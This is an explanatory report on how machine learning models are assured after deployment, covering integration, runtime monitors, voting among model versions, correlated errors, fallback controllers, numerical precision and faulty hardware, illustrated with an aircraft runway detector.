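# Assuring a machine learning model once it is deployed: integration, monitoring and updating

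## What happens to a model after it has been verified

Assurance, in safety engineering, is the production of evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Developers gather much of the evidence about a model by testing it before anyone relies on it, but some evidence can only come afterwards. Engineers have to connect the model to a real system, monitor it while it runs and update it over the years, and a mistake in any of these tasks can make a well-tested model dangerous. The deployment stage is everything they do to a verified model from its connection to a system until its retirement.

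Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) describe *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* as the first survey of methods for producing this evidence. It divides the life of a model into four stages. In data management, engineers collect, label and clean examples, and set some aside for verification. In model learning, they choose a type of model and train it, which means adjusting it until its errors on the training examples are small. In model verification, they measure its performance on examples that were not used in training, and sometimes prove mathematically that it has certain properties. If a check fails, they return to an earlier stage. Once the model passes, they move to model deployment, where they combine it with components built by conventional methods. They can then use data from operation to train the model again.

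### A runway detector and its test results

One example is the runway detector in *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), the first step of a three-step landing system. The detector draws a box around the runway in the image from the aircraft's camera. The second step finds the runway's corners and edge lines inside that box, and the third uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The detector's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it should work, is an approach between 6,000 and 280 metres from the landing threshold, no more than three degrees to either side, towards a runway with painted threshold stripes, in good weather.

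Suppose that every aircraft in an airline's fleet carries a copy of this detector, though no such fleet flies today. Airbus presented a camera-based landing aid, its Vision Landing Application, as a research project at the VivaTech fair in 2026, according to Xataka's *Airbus está probando IA en una de las maniobras más delicadas*. It could be used at remote airfields with little ground equipment and in places where satellite navigation fails or suffers interference. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* explains that AI systems in commercial aviation mostly help with maintenance and flight planning and rarely control the aircraft.

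A single test score for such a detector holds for the conditions of the test. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. By that strict standard, the detector made an error on about 20% of the images. Nearly a quarter of those errors came from images taken outside the stated approach geometry, where the detector was not claimed to work. The researchers then altered the test images with fog, blur, excess brightness and electronic noise, each at three strengths. The error rate rose in every case, to 24% in light fog and 82% under the heaviest noise. An aircraft maker would need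 a far better detector than this research model, but the change in error rate across conditions matters more here than its level.

Those conditions can be narrower than a developer realises. Bougacha and colleagues generated about 110,000 images from five sources, a mix of satellite maps and flight simulators, and kept half of the airports out of training. A detector trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images of unfamiliar airports but poorly on images from every other source. A team with access only to X-Plane would have followed good practice by testing on new runways, got a good result and missed this weakness.

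Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model receives in use and the data used to train and verify it. The journal version of the survey (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) gives four causes. The training data may represent the operating conditions badly, sometimes because the owner has begun to use the system more widely than its developers intended. A component that supplies the inputs may fail, as when a camera drifts out of focus. An adversary may tamper with the inputs. Finally, the world may change, as when an airport resurfaces a runway or people alter their behaviour in response to the model. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson consider such responses to the model especially pernicious. Moving a model to a different computer can also change its results slightly, because the new processor may represent numbers differently.

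According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, aviation certification likewise requires engineers to establish the limits of even a highly accurate model, identify the situations in which confidence in it falls, and show that these limits create no unacceptable risk.

### Integration, monitoring and updating

Ashmore and colleagues divide the deployment stage into integration, monitoring and updating. Integration links the system's sensors to the model's inputs and passes the model's outputs to the rest of the system. For the runway detector, this means working with a specific camera, onboard computer and program that receives the box. Integration also includes protecting the aircraft against the occasional wrong box. Practical limits emerge at this stage. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine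 Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, point out that an excellent neural network may need more computing power than the target hardware has, so the developers may have to produce a different model.

Monitoring covers four things. Engineers can monitor the model's inputs, for example by rejecting an image that is too dark before it reaches the detector. They can monitor the environment to confirm that the model's assumptions still hold; the aircraft's other instruments can show whether it is inside the approach geometry. They can monitor the model's internals, because radiation can flip a stored bit in a microchip and so change the detector. They can also monitor the output by placing a simple, highly reliable checking component beside the less reliable model, an old practice in safety engineering.

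Updating means managing changes to the model during the system's life. In *Implementing requirements using ML*, their practical guidance for engineers, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson expect some applications to need weekly or even nightly updates. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the whole deployment process for every update, including the tests of the integrated system, which would be demanding on a nightly schedule.

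### Three properties of a well-deployed model

The survey lists three properties that a deployed model should have. A model is fit-for-purpose if it performs as well in the deployed system as it did in verification, and if that performance is what the system needs. The same model can be fit for one system and unfit for another. For example, the runway detector might draw a box around the runway on a cockpit display for a pilot who is flying by hand on a clear day, and a missing box would matter very little. The same detector might instead feed the position estimate that steers the aircraft towards a remote airfield while satellite navigation is down. Its test score is the same in both uses, but an error rate that would be a nuisance on the display could cause a crash in the automatic system.

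Bougacha and colleagues found that which of two runway detectors performed better depended on the task. They trained one to find only runways for which the aircraft was inside the approach geometry, and the other to find runways just outside it as well. They scored both by mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or draws spurious boxes. When only the runways inside the geometry counted, the narrow detector scored 0.70 and the broad one 0.63, because the broad detector's extra boxes were false alarms. When the neighbouring runways counted too, the narrow detector scored 0.65 and the broad one 0.69. The narrow detector would therefore be better for a system that must follow the one runway ahead, and the broad one for a system that warns pilots about a nearby parallel runway.

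Similarly, Hawkins and colleagues note that the safety requirements for a cancer-screening model depend on how closely an independent clinician checks its output. Regulators seem to be taking the same view. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is moving towards requirements specific to each domain of use.

A model is tolerable if the wider system stays safe when the model occasionally gives a wrong output. Ashmore and colleagues include this property because they think it unreasonable to expect a learned model to be as reliable as conventional hardware or software. The system then has to detect wrong outputs and replace them with something acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that has to be right 80% of the time but cannot manage this on every camera frame, so the car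 acts on the majority result over a series of frames. If errors were independent from frame to frame, a majority vote over five frames would raise 80% accuracy to about 94%. The real gain is smaller because successive frames share conditions such as fog and glare. Monitors that detect wrong outputs can also reject correct ones. In the experiment by Dario and colleagues, three kinds of monitor together rejected about half of the images on which the runway detector was wrong, but they also discarded correct results on 31% of all images, which the researchers judged too many for a safety-critical system.

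A model is adaptable if engineers can change it easily and safely once it is in service. They may need to change it because of new operating conditions or new laws. For example, the detector on every one of the airline's aircraft might have to handle a new style of runway marking before the first airport adopts it.

### The assurance case

Evidence about these properties needs to be organised into a structured argument that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument and its supporting evidence are called an assurance case, or safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt assurance cases formally, in 1965. They have since spread to fields including healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, in which a main claim branches into smaller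 claims until each one is supported by a piece of evidence.

For the runway detector, Hawkins and colleagues' pattern would begin with the claim that the detector still meets its safety requirements inside the aircraft. This rests on two further claims, that the requirements hold when engineers run the complete system through a defined set of landing scenarios, and that they continue to hold in operation. The second depends partly on the design (monitors catch the foreseeable errors, and the aircraft responds acceptably to them) and partly on how the system behaves in use. The guidance covers the design argument in some detail but leaves the argument about observed behaviour to other documents. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, and the process produces 34 items of safety evidence.

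The claim has to be narrow enough to check. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act through machines such as robots, asks that the claim name the versions of the system and the model, the tasks, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. The case should also specify which changes or observations would require the operator to restrict or revalidate the system. For example, a claim about version 3 of a runway detector, on a named aircraft type, in clear daylight, with a pilot ready to take over, could be narrow enough, but "the runway detector is safe" would not be.

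Safety engineers have long complained of "paper safety", meaning safety cases that only justify a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues see a similar danger in safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which often argue that a model is safe to release because its developer found nothing wrong with it. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without crashes are only one part of the case. The developers of a machine learning model such as a runway detector have fewer design decisions to cite, because nobody wrote the rules inside it. More of their argument therefore has to rest on the system around the model and on what happens in use. Keeping a safety case up to date during operation is a separate problem.

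### Twelve methods and six open challenges

Ashmore and colleagues found twelve methods that help produce evidence in the deployment stage. The table has a short explanation of each method and the properties they judge it to support.

| Method | What it involves | Fit-for-purpose | Tolerable | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same numerical precision in training and operation | The onboard computer represents numbers as the training computer did | Yes | | |
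| Worst-case execution time | A limit on how long one output can take | Yes | Partly | |
| Monitoring for distribution shift | Comparing data in use with training data | Yes | Yes | |
| General built-in test | Checks that the system runs on itself | Yes | Yes | |
| Explaining an individual output | Showing what led to one particular result | Yes | | |
| Recording for accident investigation | Storing inputs and any changing internal state | Yes | | |
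| Monitoring the environment | Checking that the surroundings match the developers' assumptions | Yes | Yes | |
| Monitoring the health of input-providing subsystems | Watching cameras and other sensors for faults | Yes | Yes | |
| Confidence measure | A number for how likely an output is to be right | | Yes | |
| Architecture that tolerates incorrect outputs | Monitors, voting or a switch to a substitute | | Yes | |
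| Managing the update process | Moving safely from the old version to the new | | | Yes |
| Controlling fleet-wide diversity | Deciding how alike the deployed copies should be | | | Yes |

Eight methods support fit-for-purpose, six support tolerable (with worst-case execution time as a partial seventh) and two support adaptable. Four fully support both fit-for-purpose and tolerable: the monitoring of distribution shift, of the environment and of input health, and built-in test. The overlap makes sense because a warning that the runway detector has met unfamiliar conditions helps show both whether it still suits its task and whether the aircraft should ignore the detector's next box. The entries record only that a method contributes to a property, not how much, so having the most entries does not make fit-for-purpose the best-assured of the three.

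The survey also lists six open challenges:

- detecting distribution shift in time, especially in data with very many dimensions, such as images;
- knowing what to record for an accident investigation, how often, and how long to keep it;
- finding a suitable measure of confidence in a model's output;
- defining safety monitors that protect the system without cancelling the benefits of the model;
- understanding how independent several models can be if they learned from the same data;
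- monitoring and controlling diversity across a fleet.

Only two of the twelve methods, managing the update process and controlling fleet-wide diversity, support updating. Ashmore and colleagues suggested that this might be because few manufacturers, if any, had large numbers of autonomous systems in use at the time. Their 2021 conclusion contains another explanation, which is that methods for integration and monitoring often have a counterpart in conventional software engineering, whereas updating a model with data from operation has no clear one. If a lack of fleets held the methods back, they should appear once manufacturers have fleets to maintain, but if the problem was that engineers had nothing to borrow from, fleets could grow large well before anyone knew how to update them safely.

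## Architectures that survive a wrong output, from 1978

Ashmore and colleagues describe three designs for a system that must tolerate a model's wrong outputs. A simple monitor can check each output and make the model try again when the result is unreasonable. Several models can do the same task while an aggregator combines their answers. Alternatively, a switch can hand control to a simpler component that engineers have verified by conventional methods.

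### Rejecting an output and trying again

A monitor for the runway detector could use geometry. A runway 45 metres wide, seen from three kilometres away, spans a little under one degree of the camera's view. The monitor can get the distance to the runway from the aircraft's other instruments, calculate how wide the box should be, and reject one that is three times too wide. It can also reject a box in the sky, or one that has jumped across the image since the previous frame. These rules involve no machine learning, so engineers can verify them like any other short program.

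After a rejection, the model runs again. Ashmore and colleagues would use the same input only if the model's output varies from run to run. A detector that always draws the same box on the same image needs a different image, such as the next camera frame or an altered copy of the current one. In *Data Diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1986) proposed a similar method for conventional software, in which one program runs on several related inputs and a vote or an acceptance test decides which result to use. Changing the input helps when the error depends on an incidental feature, such as a reflection that vanishes a moment later. It helps much less in fog, which will still be there in the next frame.

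Rules of this kind also catch only implausible outputs. A box around a parallel taxiway of about the right width would pass every check described above. Learned monitors, which look for unfamiliar inputs, may catch some of these errors. A designer can also compare the model's outputs with those of other models.

### Voting among several versions

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed n-version programming for ordinary software in 1978. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. If the answers are numbers, the vote has to allow for small rounding differences. With three numbers, the system can take the middle one, so a single wrong answer cannot push the result outside the range of the other two.

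The benefit depends on how often the versions fail together. Suppose three models each err once in 100 cases, and the vote fails whenever at least two of them err. If their errors are independent, the chance that a given pair errs while the third model is right is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99. Multiplying this by the three possible pairs and adding the one-in-a-million chance that all three err gives 0.000298, or about 3 failures in 10,000 cases. This is less than a thirtieth of a single model's failure rate.

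Suppose that all three models share a tenth of their errors, perhaps because low sun hides the runway markings. They then fail together in 10 cases out of 10,000. Each model also errs separately in 90 cases out of 10,000, and in about 2.4 cases at least two models make these separate errors together. The vote therefore errs in about 12 cases out of 10,000, four times as often as before. Adding two more models would cut the chance coincidences to fewer than 0.1 in 10,000 but leave all 10 shared errors.

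### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, and told the students not to discuss the project with one another. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

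The researchers ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Since each input stood for an unusual radar event, they estimated that the million inputs represented about twenty years of use.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The common faults that the researchers had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the teaching at one university could not explain them.

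Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so programmers working independently make mistakes in the same places.

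Avizienis and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that a "casual programming process" in a classroom was not n-version programming. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes n-version programming as a method in which developers follow explicit rules on diversity, communication and the isolation of the teams. The critics also cited their own six-program experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

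*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a voter compares outputs and two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson could find no test of independence in the published UCLA work. They also thought that its 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. One critic, Mark Joseph, objected that two programs with different wrong answers do not form a majority, so the system would not adopt a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system left without an answer has also failed. For a deployed model, how much a missing answer matters depends on the fallback. An aircraft with a good fallback can survive a missing answer more easily than a wrong answer.

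A NASA-led project supplied the best evidence on the narrower question of whether separately written programs fail independently. David Eckhardt's group, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs written at four universities by a method close to the UCLA one. According to Knight and Leveson, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* confirmed that the failures were not independent.

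Voting among three of the Knight and Leveson programs still cut the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 for one program to 0.4 in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.01 in 10,000, so an assurance case that assumed independence would have understated the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty. American aviation rules in effect allow each of the most critical systems no more than one failure in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at that level.

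Cost also held the method back, because several versions cost several times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) observes that language models have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Geometry was again the main problem. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

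A vote among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues see as strong evidence that the method is useful. The average somewhat overstates the benefit, because a single bad program produced more than half of all the individual failures, and voting is particularly good at correcting for one bad program. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members failed on the same inputs.

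### Whether trained models make the same mistakes

N-version machine learning replaces separately written programs with separately trained models, but the models may all share the same training data. If no training image shows a runway under snow, none of the detectors trained on those images has had a chance to learn what one looks like.

Most of the recent measurements come from language models, which researchers can compare in large numbers because many have answered the same test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. In that second set, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage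 points to the agreement and sharing an architecture added about 8, so much of the excess over chance remained between models that shared neither. More accurate models also had more errors in common, which weakens the case for building a committee from the best models available.

Work from 2026 also suggests that buying models from different suppliers is weak evidence that their errors are independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how far language models err together when they judge which of two answers is better. A correlation of 0 means that two models' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases. The average was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. In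 *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), one measure of correlation was higher between model families (0.60) than within them (0.48), although the two groups of pairs also differed in model size.

A formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) turns a correlation into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.42, three voters are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and an unlimited number to only 2.4. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit. In a model where one common factor links all the errors, a majority vote cannot get below a certain error rate, however many voters there are.

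*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also weighted weak and strong models equally, which probably explains part of the gap. A carefully chosen group can outperform the best single model. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the best group of five scored 92.5% and the best single model 90.0%, a difference of about nine correct answers out of 359. That gain is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the group using the same questions they scored it on.

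Shared errors are also hard to notice during operation, because checks for disagreement can't detect them. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) recommends treating unanimity among AI systems in a new or ambiguous situation as a possible warning sign.

### Making the versions differ

Giving the same model different instructions does very little to make its failures independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. They measured the improvement from voting as a share of what would be expected if the programs failed independently. The share was 24% for groups of five programs from the same model and 44% for groups from at least two models. Changing the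 programming language made a small difference, and changing the prompt made almost none. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed, where designers often want a second opinion.

Some pairs of models differ more than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify these pairs in advance. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much smaller a file-compression program could make two models' answers when it compressed them together. Answers with shared patterns compress well together, even when their meanings differ. On ten separate tests, the most similar pairs gave the same wrong answers at a rate of 0.167 after a correction for chance, compared with 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Similarity of meaning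 alone predicted almost nothing. A designer could use such a measure to choose between candidate models, though even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

An engineer can also vary the input each model receives. Machida (2025) analyses systems that act only when two models give the same answer. If both models receive the same input, the reliability of the system is 1 − αp, where p is the first model's error rate and α is the share of those errors that the second model also makes. With p at 1% and α at 10%, an error gets through on one input in 1,000. A similar formula covers a single model that is given two versions of the input, such as an original image and a copy with added noise. In a test with two networks that read handwritten digits, the rate of undetected errors ranged from 0.33% to 0.84%, depending on which network received which image, so a designer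 would have to measure the combinations to find the best one.

Machida also describes trials in a driving simulator, where a car combined the outputs of three sizes of the same object detector by voting. The experimenters damaged the detectors by changing their parameters at random. The car could tolerate one damaged detector but was not reliably safe with more. When the system regularly replaced the detectors with clean copies, there were no collisions on any of the routes tested. This is useful evidence about memory faults and some kinds of tampering, but much weaker evidence about errors that all three detectors learned from their training data, because clean copies contain those errors too.

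Different sensors seem more promising, since a camera and a LIDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, respond to different physical conditions. Darkness impairs the camera far more than the LIDAR, though heavy fog can affect both. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, recommend sensors from several manufacturers on separate channels, and warn developers not to assume that the channels fail independently. They studied this on a converted golf cart that measured distance with both a LIDAR and a stereo camera. Two sensors can't form a majority when they disagree, so the cart trusted the LIDAR and used the camera as a check. They don't report how often both were wrong together, which an assurance case for the cart would need to include.

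### Switching to a simpler controller

If the system cannot resolve a disagreement between models, or a monitor rejects an output and a second attempt also fails, something else has to take over. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller that nobody can fully verify runs beside a simple controller that engineers have verified. A verified supervisor selects which one has control.

Many times a second, the supervisor reads the state of the system and the command that the learned controller proposes. It then checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after that command took effect. If so, the supervisor lets the command through. If not, it ignores the command and gives control to the simple controller while the system can still recover. The switch has to happen early because once an accident is obviously coming, it may be too late for any controller to prevent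 it.

This design helps an assurance case because most of the argument no longer depends on the learned controller. Engineers have to show that the supervisor switches in time, that the simple controller works from every state in which it might take over, and that the sensors behind both are sound. If the supervisor and the learned controller rely on the same neural network to perceive the road, and the network misses a pedestrian, both can treat the road as clear even though the supervisor's verified code runs correctly.

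### What takes over

The simplest fallback is a fixed safe value. Knight and Leveson give an example from the Gothenburg area, where Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs for signals and points. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. This works because a stopped train is safe enough, and the system doesn't need to determine which program was wrong. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give the wings extra lift at low speed. If they kept disagreeing, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. An aircraft can't stop in flight as a train can on the track, so this fallback works only for a function that the rest of the aircraft can do without.

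The system can also reuse the last good output. This suits a quantity that changes slowly or a fault that lasts a fraction of a second. An airliner on approach covers about 70 metres every second, so a position from two seconds ago is about 140 metres out of date. The system can update the old value using the known speed and direction, but the error still grows, so the designer needs to set a time limit after which something else takes over.

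A simple controller can cope for longer, but it performs worse. In a car, it might only be able to stay in the lane and brake to a halt. That would be acceptable on an empty street but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, so the fallback needs its own operating conditions and tests.

Ashmore and colleagues note that a person can be the monitor that spots a wrong output or the fallback that takes control. People can handle situations that no designer foresaw, but they need time to understand what is happening. A car at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in the five seconds that a distracted driver might take to respond. A meta-analysis, which is a statistical summary of many experiments, found evidence that with more automation people perform better and have less work while it functions, but do worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that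 taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned in 2019 whether it applies to complex real workplaces, and Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that their critics had not properly tested it. Until there is better evidence, a designer who relies on a human fallback should measure how well people take over from that particular system, including after hours in which nothing has gone wrong.

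### How strict the monitor should be

Both the simple output monitor and the Simplex supervisor need a threshold for intervention, and a badly chosen one can cancel either the protection or the model's benefits.

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a parked van, and the fallback is to brake in a straight line. On a dry road, with braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop, plus 2 metres for a tenth of a second's delay. A monitor must therefore intervene at least 27 metres from the van to prevent a collision. If its designer assumes a wet road and half the braking force, it has to intervene at 52 metres. The learned controller might steer smoothly around the van from 40 metres away, but the monitor intervenes before then, so the car brakes hard for every parked vehicle. If the designer avoids this by setting the threshold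 at 15 metres, the learned controller has room to steer around the van. But if it fails to steer, the car hits the van at about 14 metres per second, or 50 kilometres an hour, even on a dry road.

A monitor that estimates the road's grip could use 27 metres on a dry road and 52 metres on a wet one. That recovers much of the lost performance, but the grip estimate is now critical to safety and needs its own evidence.

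False alarms matter even when a monitor is fairly accurate, because most outputs of a good model are right. Suppose a model is wrong once in 100 outputs, and a monitor catches 90% of the errors but also rejects 5% of the correct outputs. In 10,000 outputs, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 errors and rejects 495 correct outputs, so about 85% of its interventions replace a right answer with the fallback. This may be acceptable if the fallback is harmless, as when a car ignores one camera frame and uses the next, but if each rejection means an emergency stop or an abandoned landing, the monitor may create more danger than it removes.

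The monitors in Dario and colleagues' runway experiment discarded correct results on 31% of all images, which is a poor trade-off. An aircraft with those monitors would have to rely on its fallback for a large part of the approach. At a remote airfield with satellite navigation down, the detector may be on board because there is no good fallback.

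## Checking that the running model is the one that was verified, from the early 2000s

Monitors and voting mostly guard against errors that a model has learned. Other errors appear only when the model runs on its target machine. The onboard computer may store numbers in a different format from the training computer. The compiler, which translates the model into instructions for a particular chip, may reorder or approximate some of the arithmetic. An output may be correct but arrive too late. A chip may have a defect, or radiation may flip one of its bits (a single-event upset). In a large online service, a request may reach a server set up for something else. In each case, the model in use differs slightly from the one that was tested.

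### How rounding can change the answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number, so they round after most operations. Many neural networks use a 16-bit format called bfloat16 (BF16). Between 1 and 2, BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078.

Suppose the runway detector labels a box as a runway or a taxiway by picking the label with the higher score. The runway score is the sum of 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027, and the taxiway score is 1.0040. In exact arithmetic, the runway score is 1.0043, so the detector picks runway. In BF16, 1 plus 0.0016 rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. The taxiway score is just above the midpoint between 1 and 1.0078, so it rounds up to 1.0078, and the detector picks taxiway.

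If the chip adds the two small numbers first, the runway score rounds up as well and the labels tie. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three numbers to show that the order of addition matters. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run many large models, split long sums into parts and calculate them in parallel. The order can change with the type and number of GPUs and with how many requests they process together.

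Yuan and colleagues ran four language models under 12 combinations of these conditions. The models wrote one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and always chose the most probable one, which in theory produces the same text every time. But in BF16, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy on those problems did not vary. Matching the numerical precision of training and operation, one of the survey's twelve methods, would not have prevented the variation in BF16, because all 12 BF16 runs had the same precision.

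In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with another 16-bit format, FP16, on identical hardware. Across six small language models, the two formats produced different text for between 49% and 100% of prompts. The texts usually diverged where the top two candidate tokens had nearly equal scores, and one changed token then altered everything after it. Recalculating the last layer in 32 bits whenever the top two scores were within 0.001 raised the share of identical outputs by as much as 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time. The benefit disappeared when the GPU processed eight or more requests together.

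Changing the format can change a model's text without changing whether it is correct. When one of these models wrote short programs, the text was identical in the two formats for only 26% of the tasks, but for 98% of them the programs either both worked or both failed. On school mathematics problems, however, 19% of the same model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

An engineer therefore has to decide how closely the outputs must match. For the runway detector, the requirement might be that every corner of the box lies within two pixels of its position on the development computer. Ashmore and colleagues suggest on-target testing, which means testing on the hardware the deployed system will use. The engineer could run the verification images on both computers and investigate every image that breaks the two-pixel limit. The result holds for that chip, compiler and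 set of options, so changing any of them requires a new test.

### Deadlines and watchdogs

Suppose the aircraft's camera takes ten images a second and the detector needs 40 milliseconds for each. If another program occupies the memory and one image takes 300 milliseconds, the aircraft flies about 21 metres before the detector returns the box. This delay would not show in an average time, so engineers look for the worst-case execution time.

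Engineers can set a time limit by measuring many runs and adding a margin to the longest, though the worst case may not occur during the measurements. They can also calculate a limit from the program and a description of the processor, but this is difficult when several programs share the processor's memory. Many image networks do the same arithmetic for every image, which makes their running time easier to predict. But a detector often ends by removing duplicate boxes, which takes longer when there are more boxes. A time limit also determines when the system should stop waiting and use its fallback, which may be why the survey lists this method as partly supporting "tolerable".

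Engineers already had other checks for conventional software by the early 2000s. A watchdog timer is a countdown that a program has to restart regularly. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the system can restart the program. A behavioural monitor checks that the program acts as expected, for example that it does not use too much memory. Ashmore and colleagues call these checks a partial solution to built-in test, because machine learning models also need more specific checks. A network usually does as many multiplications for a wrong answer as for a right one, so a wrong answer arrives on time and uses a normal amount of memory.

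For *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), Memon, Graczyk and colleagues put a circuit board running a small image classifier in a proton beam and repeatedly gave it ten images, none of which showed a bird. In one block of 100 classifications, the first 61 were correct and the other 39 were all "bird". Only the comparison with the known labels revealed the fault. The program kept running and gave answers at the usual interval of 23 to 24 milliseconds, the operating system recorded no error, and the power supply looked normal. A test of a small part of the memory had passed just before the block began.

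The beam was far more intense than natural radiation, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often such faults happen. It does show that a watchdog can miss one. The workload also stopped seven times, which a watchdog could have detected.

### How common faulty chips are

Manufacturing defects can have the same effect as radiation. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, analysed the computers in Google's data centres. They estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that manufacturing tests missed, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but gives a wrong result. A service that runs on 10,000 chips would have about ten chips that cause such errors.

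Faulty chips produce errors intermittently. Among machine learning chips that Google knew to be defective, the median rate was about one wrong output per 1,100 hours (45 days) of checking. A one-minute self-test at start-up would therefore probably miss such a chip, unless the test happened to trigger the defect.

Mitra and colleagues report how Google found defective machines of one server type. Tests before the machines began work found 12%, and tests during idle time or while machines were out of service found another 29%. Investigations of crashes and other suspicious events found 49%, and checks inside important applications found the remaining 10%. Self-testing therefore accounted for about two fifths of the detections, and for a smaller share of all defective machines if some were never found.

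### Checks made for neural networks

A simple way to check a network in service is to give it stored inputs with known answers. If the runway detector takes 40 milliseconds per image, testing one image a second uses 4% of its time. A lasting fault that affects the test image would show up within about a second, or 70 metres of flight. This method misses a fault that spoils one camera image and then disappears. It can also miss a fault that matters only for certain images, such as those with snow, so the stored images need some variety.

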